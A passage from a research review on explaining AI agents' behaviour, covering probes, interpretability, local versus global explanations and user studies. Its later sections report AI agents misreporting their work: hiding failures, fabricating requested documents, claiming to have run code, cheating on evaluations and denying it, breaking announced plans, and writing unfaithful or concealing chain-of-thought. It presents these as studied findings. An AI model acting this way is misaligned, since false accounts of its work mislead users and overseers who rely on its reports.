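| Qwen3-8B | Be honest | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The average rate fell from 56.9% to 16.3%, a drop of 40.6 percentage points and a relative reduction of about 71%. Xu and colleagues describe the drop as 40.6% rather than 40.6 percentage points.

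It is unclear how much of this is due to the probe, because the researchers didn't compare MCAIR with giving every agent the same review prompts regardless of risk. They also tested the reviews only on impossible tasks, where admitting failure is always correct. On an ordinary task, a false alarm might lead an agent to report failure when it had succeeded.

The reviews don't always work, either. One agent couldn't find a document about the Human Genome Project and used one with a similar title instead. The probe kept giving high scores and the software kept prompting the agent for corrections, but the agent still claimed success in its final report without mentioning the substitution.

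### Why a web agent invents a button

Researchers might learn more from a probe if they could work out what its signal represents. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for one common error, choosing an action that isn't available. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B use live websites and gave it a list of the actions available on each page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when it had to find a Tesla on the website of the car dealer CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among its options.

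The researchers first translated the activations in the model's later layers into the words they made most likely. Just before the model invented an action, these were usually general labels such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The model seemed to have chosen a sensible strategy without checking whether the page allowed it. Of the study's findings, this is the closest to an answer a user could understand.

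A linear probe predicted invented actions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. The researchers then *steered* the model by changing its activations along a direction that a probe had learned. The best version corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. This shows that the direction affects the model's choice of action, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. Both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format, so the direction must depend partly on the format of the list.

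Attempts to find the responsible parts of the network were less successful. The best combination of changes to individual components corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Amplifying single layers produced invalid actions, but these were often garbled code, whereas the model's usual invalid actions look plausible.

The relevant input was also hard to isolate. Scrambling the list of actions often changed the model's choice, but in about half of the valid steps the model had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history. The researchers also removed the model's chosen action from the list to create matching pairs of valid and invented actions, but the model invented an action in only 38% of these cases. By the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, so they were no longer comparable.

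Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current methods can detect and steer the agent's decision but can't explain how the agent makes it. They studied one small model and one kind of error, so other models or errors may involve a simpler mechanism. But agents typically have long histories and changing surroundings, both of which make controlled comparisons difficult.

### Who can look inside

Most users of commercial models couldn't apply these methods even if they worked perfectly. Attribution requires the probability of an action under many altered histories, and probes require the model's activations. Xu and colleagues note that customers who can reach a closed model only through its provider's interface can't use MCAIR unless the provider supplies comparable data. Each model also needs its own probe, and a probe may not transfer to new kinds of tasks. When the researchers left web research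 out of the training data for Qwen3-8B's probe, the probe's AUC on those tasks was 0.50, no better than chance. A few labelled examples raised it to 0.84.

A provider could run the probe itself and show customers the risk score, but customers would have to trust the provider's testing. Tool results and file changes are easier to check independently, because a customer can compare the log with the files and accounts the agent worked on.

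## One action or the whole range of abilities

Most of the methods so far answer a question about one action. Verma and colleagues instead use software to describe all the abilities it detects in an agent, before anyone asks. If a user has just watched an agent do something strange, they want to know about that action, and a list of abilities could make the answer hard to find. But a user deciding whether to give the agent another job needs to know its limits, which an account of its last action may not reveal.

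### One step to the left

In the corridor game, Link's second keystroke moves him from cell 3 to cell 2, away from the door in cell 7. The table shows the kind of answer each approach would produce if a user asked, "Why are you walking away from the door?" No single agent could give all of them, since only some agents have a planning model, stored goals or learned values.

| Approach | Answer | What it covers | What it omits |
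|---|---|---|---|
| Record of events | Link turned left and moved from cell 3 to cell 2. | The actions so far | Any reason |
| Causal links | The step brings Link next to the key, which he needs to open the door. | The rest of this plan | Why he doesn't fight Ganon first |
| Comparison with a foil | Getting the key first takes ten keystrokes, and fighting Ganon first takes fourteen. | Two routes through this room | Whether the agent compared them |
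| Goals and beliefs | I want to open the door, and I don't have the key. | The reasons the program stored | Why it chose this order |
| Correcting the user | The door opens only with the key. | One gap in the user's knowledge | Anything else the user has wrong |
| Expected outcomes | I expect to get the key, defeat Ganon and leave, for a reward of 11. Turning back now would earn 9. | The future the agent expects from here | Other rooms |
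| Self-report | I'm getting the key first because it's quicker. | Whatever the user asks about | Evidence that this was the reason |
| Attribution | The words "locked door" in the instructions made this step more likely. | One influence on this step | How the agent used those words |
| Capability description | Link can reach and pick up the key, reach and defeat Ganon, reach the door and, with the key, open it. | Every room where the conditions hold | Why he is going left now |

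Suppose that in the next room Ganon stands between Link and the key. The searching agent wins there, and the rule-following agent loses. The causal-link answer is true of both agents in the first room, so the user can't use it to predict whether their agent will win or lose in the second.

The user can find a warning in the capability descriptions, because only the rule-following agent needs the key to defeat Ganon. But the descriptions cover only what the agent can achieve, so the user can't tell from them whether Link will wait, wander about or walk into the monster.

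The same condition partly explains the step to the left. The rule-following agent can't defeat Ganon without the key, so fighting first wasn't an option. The searching agent can do the two tasks in either order, and its description doesn't explain why it would choose one order over the other. A capability description therefore helps to explain a choice only when the alternative is beyond the agent's abilities.

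Adding more detail to the description wouldn't explain the step to the left. Even the agent's complete policy, which lists an action for every state, would include that step without giving a reason for it.

More answers about single actions may not show users the agent's limits either, since they may never think to ask about the room where it fails.

### Keys against capabilities

Verma and colleagues tested whether capability descriptions help people. They recruited 108 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and randomly divided them into two groups of 54. Everyone read the rules of the game, then one group read descriptions of the keys and the other read descriptions of the six capabilities. After each description, participants chose a phrase that summarised it, from five options for a key or eight for a capability.

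Both groups then answered the same five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game and asked which sequence of actions Link could take to get from the first to the second. The five possible answers were written as keystrokes for one group and as capabilities for the other. A sixth question contained its own answer, and the researchers discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong.

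The paper reports 23 discarded responses, but its results cover 41 people in the key group and 43 in the capability group, so 24 are missing. The difference of one is too small to affect the conclusions.

The capability group was faster on average on all five questions (p < 0.05 for each). If the descriptions had no effect, a difference at least as large on any one question would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The group also gave more correct answers, but the researchers report significance tests only for the times.

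Participants understood the capability descriptions well. All 43 chose the right summary for four of the six capabilities. For going next to the door, 91% chose correctly and the rest chose "go next to wall". For picking up the key, 84% were right and the rest chose "break key".

The comparison between the groups is harder to interpret because their answer options differed. In one question, an option for the key group was a string of about a dozen keystrokes. Participants had to trace these across the grid and remember that some only turn Link. A capability such as "go next to key" replaces several keystrokes, so capability plans are necessarily shorter. People would probably have checked them faster even if a person had written the descriptions in a few minutes.

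Shorter plans are arguably the benefit that capabilities offer, and the study supports describing agents in larger units for that reason. It doesn't settle whether to explain one action or the whole range of abilities, because both groups received general descriptions and neither received an explanation of a single action. "W moves Link up if he faces up and nothing blocks him" applies in every room, just as "defeat Ganon" does.

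The questions were also about what Link *can* do, not what a particular agent *will* do, so participants could answer them from the rules and pictures without knowing whether the agent searches or follows a fixed rule. The study therefore doesn't show that capability summaries help people predict an agent's individual actions.

### Which moments to show

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) compared local explanations, which cover single decisions, with global explanations, which cover a whole policy. In the study, 133 people watched short videos of three agents that had learned to play Pacman with different priorities. The local explanation was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that influenced each decision. The global explanation was the selection of moments shown, chosen either by a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or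 at random.

HIGHLIGHTS-DIV looks for varied moments in which the choice of action matters. The original HIGHLIGHTS program measures the importance of a state s by the gap between the best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

For the agent that learned to play Link, the step away from the door has an importance of only 2, because the best keystroke has a value of 11 and the worst 9. When Link has the key and faces Ganon, pressing E has a value of 17. Pressing D loses the game and has a value of −1, so the importance is 18. A short summary would show the fight and could easily leave out the step that puzzled the user.

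Participants who saw the selected moments were better at identifying what mattered to each agent, whether or not they also saw saliency maps. Without the maps, the selected moments also helped them pick the better player. The maps made no statistically significant difference, though people who saw both the maps and the selected moments tended to describe the agents' strategies best.

Huber and colleagues also point out a problem in many studies of local explanations. Researchers have to choose which decisions to explain, and a good selection may teach participants about the whole policy, so the apparent benefit of the explanations may come partly from the selection.

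### Combining local and global explanations

Saliency maps are hard to interpret, so their poor results don't show that local explanations in general are ineffective. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) replaced the maps with bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected. They tested 127 people with driving agents and 159 with Pacman agents. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it favored speed over staying in the right-hand lane.

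The reward bars helped in both settings, while selecting important moments helped only in Pacman. Adding selected moments to the bars made no significant difference overall. For a driving agent with two similar priorities, people who saw the bars with selected moments were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw the bars with randomly chosen moments, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

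Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured the bars, because they showed almost exactly what participants had to report. A question about how the agent would behave in unfamiliar traffic might have favoured the selected moments.

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024) asked more varied questions in *xSRL*. Their 270 participants watched an agent try to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with its actions. One version of the agent had no protection against the attack, and three others had different safety mechanisms. Participants had to say what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it chose that action, and whether it would succeed.

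The local explanation gave the expected reward and risk at particular moments. The global explanation was a graph of the agent's policy, with groups of similar states as points and actions as arrows between them. The combined explanation added the reward and risk estimates to the graph.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
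| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combination works best, but for the unprotected agent it did no better than the graph alone. For the protected agents, its advantage was 3.7 percentage points, or ten more correct answers out of 270.

In the paper's separate figures for the three protected agents, one gained about one percentage point and another lost about one, so nearly all the benefit came from the third. The paper gives the graph's score for that agent as 40.2%, which doesn't fit the average of 73.7%, though 67.8% would.

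These averages also combine the "why" question with the questions about what the agent would do and whether it would succeed. As a result, they can't show whether local explanations helped with reasons and global ones with predictions, which would be the most useful comparison. The graphs were poor at predicting single actions. For the protected agents, the combined graph's prediction matched the agent's real action only about a third of the time.

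In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) treat the two kinds of explanation as complementary. Their software summarises how a team of agents divides and orders its tasks. The researchers argue that this summary doesn't explain local decisions, so the software also answers questions about when agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. For example, it might report that two robots haven't started task C because another robot may need to finish task B first.

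The summaries and the answers both did better than earlier methods that Boggess and colleagues had adapted for comparison. In a study with 20 people, the summaries raised the average score from 3.1 to 4.25 out of 6. In another with 21 people, the answers improved predictions for all three kinds of question. But the researchers didn't compare summaries with answers, or test whether people did better with both than with one.

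A user's question can also determine what a global explanation contains. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents a system that answers questions about a policy with clips of the agent's behaviour. A user puzzled by Link could ask for other games in which he moves away from the door. If he collects a key afterwards in every clip, that would suggest a general pattern, but the clips wouldn't show whether he does so because it is quicker.

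### Choosing the level of detail

The level of detail is separate from scope. "Link is fetching the key" is less detailed than "Link pressed A", but both describe a single moment. The two are easy to confuse because a description such as "Defeat Ganon" is both less detailed than a keystroke and broader in scope than an account of one fight.

*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose how much detail they see while a language-model agent analyses data. A slider has five levels: the title of each stage, a short summary, a list of steps, the detailed actions, and the full log. The researchers compared this interface with raw logs and with a three-layer summary based on *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system designed to help developers diagnose failures.

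Fifteen people, five per interface, each attempted two tasks. They succeeded in 50% of the tasks with raw logs and 90% with either layered interface. People with the slider moved it 162 times in total, often after a warning or when the agent finished a step, so they wanted different levels at different moments.

The success rates come from only ten tasks per interface, with five, nine and nine successes. Both layered interfaces also displayed warnings about suspicious steps, which the raw logs lacked, so the layers may not explain all of the improvement. The slider's small advantage in speed over the three-layer summary was not statistically significant.

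Software could instead choose a level of detail for each user, but a user's knowledge of the software may be a poor guide. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) found no relationship between how well 58 people knew an app and how much detail they wanted. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested explanations adapted by a language model to different kinds of user. In a construction example, evaluators recognised only 36.7% of the explanations meant for non-experts as such. Until software gets better at adapting explanations, it seems safer to start with a short answer and let users ask for more.

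### An experiment on scope

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement by varying the scope of explanations separately from their level of detail. Participants would watch the searching agent and the rule-following agent play the corridor game. One group would then receive an explanation of the step to the left, another a general description of what each agent can do, a third both, and a fourth neither. Within each group that received an explanation, half would read it in terms of keystrokes and half in terms of capabilities, and both versions would take about the same time to read.

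Everyone would answer the same questions with the same options. They would identify why each agent went left and predict its next move and what would happen in new rooms, including the one where Ganon blocks the way to the key. The researchers could check the reasons by building a room where fighting first is the shorter route and seeing which agent still goes for the key. They would report the scores for reasons, next moves and new rooms separately.

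If people with only the local explanation made equally good predictions about the new rooms as those with the general description, there would be little need to describe an agent's abilities in advance. If people with only the general description identified the reasons as well as those with the local explanation, explaining single actions would add little. If the first group did better at identifying reasons and the second at predicting, systems should offer both.

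The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with an agent that has far more abilities. Link's six capabilities fit on a page, but a coding agent's would not, and a user searching a long description may miss the one condition that matters.

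## Whether the answers are true

An explanation can cover exactly what the user asked about and still be false. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they judge explanations by different standards. Mayne and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it helps others predict what the model will do in similar cases. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) call reasoning text faithful only if it matches the computation the model performed.

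An explanation can meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, the rule-following agent falsely claims that it gets the key first to save keystrokes. A user who believes this will still predict the agent's actions correctly in every room where that route is shorter.

### What an answer can be true to

| The answer matches | How to test it | What remains open if it passes |
|---|---|---|
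| The planning model | Compute the answer again from the model | Whether the model describes the agent and its surroundings |
| The observed behaviour | Compare the answer with the trajectory | Why the agent acted |
| The causes of the choice | Change the supposed cause and run the agent again | Whether other causes also mattered |
| Future conduct | Record the prediction, then watch the agent in new situations | What happens in situations nobody tried |

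Proofs belong in the first row. Suppose an engineer writes a planning model of the corridor game and uses it to explain the rule-following agent. Software can prove that no plan in the model is shorter than getting the key first, and give this as the agent's reason. The explanation is false even though the proof about the model is correct. In a room where fighting Ganon first is shorter, the model predicts that the agent will fight first, but the agent walks to the key. That one game shows that the model doesn't describe the agent correctly.

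The theorems about capability descriptions have the same limit, since only evidence about the agent can show whether it meets their assumptions.

An answer can also match what the agent believes and still be wrong about the world. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) describes an agent that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation, while a language model writes a sentence to explain each adjustment. For ten steps, the researchers added 600 megawatts to the demand readings. At the last of these steps, real demand was 52,180 megawatts, below the forecast of 52,300, but the agent's reading was 52,780. GPT-4o explained that the agent had increased generation because demand was edging above the forecast.

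None of the 30 explanations from three language models mentioned anything odd about the readings. The test was hard because the false readings shifted the agent's estimate by at most 490 megawatts, and its usual error was about 400. Raval and colleagues didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the change.

### Reports of past actions

An agent's reports of its past actions are the easiest to check because they can be compared with the trajectory. In April 2025, Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When questioned, the model defended these claims with more false ones, such as that it had used a laptop outside the chat.

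*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) measured how often agents hide a failure. It tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed because a tool was broken or information was missing. An agent counted as hiding its failure if its final report indicated success but its trajectory didn't, the same comparison MCAIR uses. GPT-5 judged the reports.

| What went wrong | Average share of failures hidden | Lowest | Highest |
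|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90% (Kimi-K2) |
| The agent could not open the file and used a similar one | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama-3.1-405B) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| The agent had no download tool | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The document to download did not exist | 58.4% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

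The paper gives an average of 60.7% for the last row, but its figures for the 11 models average 58.4%.

In the two download tasks, agents sometimes wrote the missing document themselves, saved it under the requested name, and gave no sign that they had made it up. This happened in about 22% of runs without a download tool and 45% of runs in which the document didn't exist. GPT-5 also often wrote such files but labelled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted those runs as honest.

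These models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills on tasks with fixed rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model examined for rule-breaking attempted it in some runs. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely told a user that it had not taken an action, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

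### Error, misunderstanding and deceit

A false report may be an *error*, for example because the agent misread a result or its software deleted the start of the task from its context. In a *misunderstanding*, the agent and the user disagree about what a word or rule covers. *Deceit* requires the agent to have the correct information and report something else to make the user believe it.

AISI uses the word "cheating" without assuming any intent to deceive. The models often described their actions as allowed, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

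Guo and colleagues define "deception" as a mismatch between an agent's report and its trajectory. They suggest two causes that involve no plan to deceive. Training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and a broken tool often returns only a short error message, with no instruction about what to do next.

Some cases are hard to explain as missing information. One agent searched a file for the dose of a drug, got the result "Dose found: None", and reported a specific dose anyway. The result was in its context, but this doesn't establish that the agent used it or meant to mislead anyone.

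Follow-up questions could help separate these cases. Researchers could ask "Which files did you open?" as well as "Did you cheat?". An agent that lists the files correctly but denies cheating may disagree about what counts as cheating. If the list is wrong, researchers could show the agent its log and ask again. A corrected answer would suggest an error. If the agent still denies what the log shows, they could vary what it stands to lose by admitting it. Denials that appear only when the agent has more to lose would be strong evidence of deceit. AISI's results show whether an agent admits an action and whether it calls the action wrong, but not whether a false answer is an error or a lie.

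### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model's chain of thought can be unfaithful in several ways, and Davies and Bearman match each with its own test.

The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to support it. To detect this, researchers add a hint that changes the model's answer, as in the experiment with Qwen3-8B, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In an early test of this kind in April 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only 25% of the cases where it had used them.

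A model may also need to write before it can answer, even though the words don't describe what it is computing, because each extra piece of text gives the network another round of computation. Researchers test whether the written reasoning affects the answer by deleting or changing parts of it. If a model playing Link writes that getting the key first is shorter, they could change the sentence to "fighting Ganon first is shorter" and let the model continue. If Link still goes for the key, that sentence probably didn't guide the choice.

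The exact wording of the model's reasoning could also contain hidden information. To test for this, researchers can paraphrase the reasoning and have the model continue from the new version. If its performance drops, the model was using something in the original wording beyond its ordinary meaning.

No single test detects all of these problems, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a full set of tests. They reviewed disclosures up to October 2026 and found that none of the three leading developers does this. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure faithfulness differently, so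 their results can't show whose models are more faithful.

GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. If a model doesn't need written reasoning to reach its answer, the reasoning it writes may leave out the real reasons. Separately, Astra could use its greater control over its chain of thought to hide its reasons, though Davies and Bearman point out that having the ability doesn't mean a model will use it. Anthropic also found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in an earlier version, but Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

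In AISI's tests, models often broke a rule without mentioning it in their reasoning, so someone reading the chain of thought can miss the violation. In other cases, the reasoning showed a model considering whether an action would be cheating before taking it.

Some systems have a separate language model explain the agent's choices. In a second experiment with the electricity agent, Raval and colleagues picked steps where the agent changed generation in the wrong direction even though its own planner rated an opposite change as better. They asked three language models to each explain 20 of these choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16, and Gemini justified 19. The explanations cited the right numbers but presented the bad choice as sensible, for example as a way to save costs.

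These rates don't show how often the stated reasons were false, because an accurate account of a bad decision also gives the agent's reason for it. The language models never saw the planner's scores, so they could only infer a reason from the demand figures and the action. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that it had a good reason, and told the models to leave out the mathematics. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try a neutral question, and that their logs don't record how they picked the 20 cases. The result is therefore a warning about a common way of asking for explanations, but it comes from models that are now well behind the best ones.

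### Whether agents do what they announce

An agent's plan is useful to a user only if the agent tends to follow it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do what they announce in six simple games. Each model was given the rules, the action it had publicly announced, and the other players' announcements, and then chose its real action in private. On average, the nine models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

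In one game, three players start with five tokens each and decide how many to put into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If all three announce that they will contribute five tokens and then do so, each ends up with 7.5. A player who contributes nothing instead ends up with 10, and the others get 5 each. Shi and colleagues call the possible gain the deception incentive:

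Γᵢ = max uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a).

Here a is the list of announced actions, uᵢ is player i's payoff, and a₋ᵢ is what the others announced. The maximum is over every action aᵢ that player i could take. In this example, the incentive is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5.

Breaking an announcement doesn't always hurt the other players. In another game, everyone loses heavily unless somebody volunteers, so if all the players have announced that they won't, one who volunteers anyway helps the whole group. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but only 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at its expense.

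The figure of 56.6% is a poor guide to how often working agents abandon their plans. The researchers wrote the announcements, so the models were departing from commitments they hadn't made. The researchers also told the models to maximise their own payoff, and the game had no penalty for breaking an announcement. A second language model rated the reasoning behind the broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the reasoning in the majority of cases showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. This looks more like ignoring the announcement than like deceit, although the models had to keep their reasons brief and may have left things out.

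*When Agents Lie*, a study of repeated games by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to testing deceit. Three models each wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from an announcement were already in the private plan, so in those cases the models hadn't changed their minds after announcing. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so a rate from one game isn't a general measure of a model's honesty.

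### Whether agents can predict their own behaviour

Users may also ask how an agent tends to behave, for example whether it would abandon a correct answer if someone disagreed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 versions of language models on nine evaluations of such tendencies. They then asked each model to predict how its rates of these behaviors would vary across conditions, such as different school subjects, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

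When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The correlation was at least as high, at 0.28, when the same questions were about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still, at 0.35, for other models' answers about themselves. The models' answers seem to reflect roughly how AI systems behave, and little that is specific to each model. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. Its predictions for harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general.

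Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations are informative, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks were different. Their models explained a decision they had just made, and the explanation helped predict a closely related one. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to describe their general tendencies before making any decision. An agent's explanation of a particular choice may therefore deserve more trust than its description of its general tendencies.

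Testing the agent instead of asking it doesn't always solve the problem. Blandfort and Pawar also tested each model in new scenarios generated from the same descriptions. The correlation between the models' behaviour in these scenarios and in the original evaluations was only 0.14, although it was 0.56 for an evaluation of harmful behaviour by agents. A capability description could similarly mislead users whose situations differ from the tests in ways the vocabulary doesn't cover.

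### Whether agents know what they can do

Before assigning a task, a user may ask how likely the agent is to succeed. *Calibration* is how well the agent's stated probabilities match its success rate, and *discrimination* is how well those probabilities separate tasks it will complete from tasks it won't.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On long tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Some models learned from earlier failures in their context and made better decisions about which tasks to accept, while others didn't. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, so their poor decisions came mainly from overestimating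 their chances.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent had less information beforehand. The difference wasn't always statistically significant.

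A user can correct for poor calibration more easily than for poor discrimination. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 22. One gives every task a 77% chance of success. The other gives 90% to the tasks it will complete and about 73% to the rest. Both sets of estimates average about 77%, but a user can tell from the second agent's estimates which tasks to give it.

Discrimination can also look better than it is. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small agents carried out simulated household tasks and stated their confidence at every step. Successful and failed attempts differ in length, so when one score covers all the steps, a formula that only counts steps can do as well as a real estimate. The fairest comparison is before the first step, when counting steps gives no information. At that point, an untrained 7-billion-parameter agent stated exactly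 50% confidence for all 64 tasks in one test.

### Better questions and better training

The evidence partly supports one defense of self-reports, that many of these failures come from badly worded questions and a lack of suitable training rather than from a fixed limit on what agents can report.

Many of Guo and colleagues' instructions required an answer in a set format, such as one option from a list, which left agents little room to mention a broken tool. Removing this requirement lowered the share of hidden failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-K2. In a separate test, telling agents not to guess and to report any problems lowered GLM-4.5's share from 77.5% to 30%.

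Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by asking agents to look for bugs in their work instead of assessing whether it would succeed. This change is easy to make, but any question that makes an overconfident agent more pessimistic about everything will improve its calibration, without necessarily helping it recognise which tasks it will fail.

Training can have larger effects, as the work on confessions and on hints showed. Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's training against deception probably explains why GPT-5 never hid the failure when a document didn't exist. Yet on a very similar task, where the download tool was missing, GPT-5 hid 72.5% of its failures. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before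 training. The improvement also didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

A measured rate of true answers therefore applies only to the model, question and kind of task tested, and developers need to measure it again when any of these changes. Davies and Bearman recommend testing faithfulness before and after the later stages of training for every major release, and across several subject areas. They also want qualified outsiders to have access to the raw chain of thought, which outsiders need to repeat the developers' tests. Some developers have already given this access to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, for a pilot study of risks.

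## Whether the answers help people

An answer can be true without helping the user, perhaps because they already knew it or because it is too long to read. Researchers look for benefits in user studies, but the results are hard to compare because the studies measure different things.

| Outcome | Typical measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users rate an explanation or choose between two | Whether they learned anything |
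| Felt understanding | Users rate how well they understand the agent | Whether they are right |
| Correct prediction | Users say what the agent will do next | Whether the prediction matters to their task |
| Better decisions | Researchers score the result of the user's task | Which part of the system helped |
| Warranted trust | Researchers check whether users trust correct results and distrust wrong ones | How users would judge a better or worse agent |

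An answer can increase a user's satisfaction or trust but lead to a worse decision. The rule-following agent falsely claims that it gets the key first to save keystrokes. This may satisfy a user, who then sends the agent into the room where it loses. If the agent had said that it always heads for the key, whatever is in the way, the user would have trusted it less and made a better decision.

Satisfaction still matters, because people who find the answers tiresome will stop asking. But satisfaction ratings can substitute for measures of the other outcomes only if the two are correlated, and often they aren't.

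### Planning a family's afternoon

In their user study, Fouilhé and colleagues measured both decisions and opinions in the same people. They gave 131 participants the family afternoon with 19 activities, each worth one to three points, and 224 conflicts. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination worth the most points, and a higher score earned a larger bonus.

One group used a template interface, which had a fixed list of questions and answered them in ready-made sentences. The other used the language-model interface, where they could type a question or click on a suggested one. The same algorithm found the conflicts for both groups, so the study compares two ways of delivering the same information.

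| | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score (maximum 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Given how much individual scores varied, the true difference is probably between 1.2 points in favour of the templates and 1.8 in favour of the language model, so conversation is unlikely to help much, at least for this task. Yet people rated the language-model interface significantly more helpful for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

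They may have been right about the difficulty. A popular suggested question was whether any other goals would fit alongside the current ones. The software answered it by checking every remaining goal, so one click replaced many template questions. On average, each person's 11.4 questions led to 41.7 queries. Both groups used nearly all of their 15 minutes, so their times could not have differed much.

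The same suggestion may also help explain why scores barely differed. The best plan leaves out drinks with friends, although they are worth three points, as much as any other activity. Someone who includes the drinks and then asks only what else will fit can't reach the maximum. They have to ask what they could gain by dropping an activity. Neither interface could recommend a swap because neither had access to the points.

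In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no reliable correlation. Fouilhé and colleagues see this as a sign that the language-model interface is most useful to people who engage with it.

The correlation doesn't show that asking questions raised anyone's score. Motivated participants may ask more questions and also try more plans. The correlation was somewhat weaker, at 0.25, for the number of questions per plan tried. Motivation should have had a similar effect in the template group, but people there could ask many questions by going through the activities one by one, so the two groups' counts aren't equivalent. Researchers could test for a causal effect by limiting how many questions randomly chosen participants may ask.

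The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already made that comparison. In that study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) tested 100 online workers in each of three planning domains. People who could ask about conflicts between goals found better trade-offs than people who couldn't.

Together, the two studies suggest that information about conflicts improves people's decisions, while a conversational interface mainly improves how they feel about getting that information. The comparison is indirect because Fouilhé and colleagues had redesigned the interface and added new kinds of question. They also excluded anyone who never used the explanations, so the ratings leave out people who saw no reason to ask.

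### Finding a question to ask

The language-model interface suggested questions because lay users in the pilot study had a lot of trouble forming their own. They also used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. In the main study, 61.7% of the 1,679 questions in the language-model group came from the suggestions.

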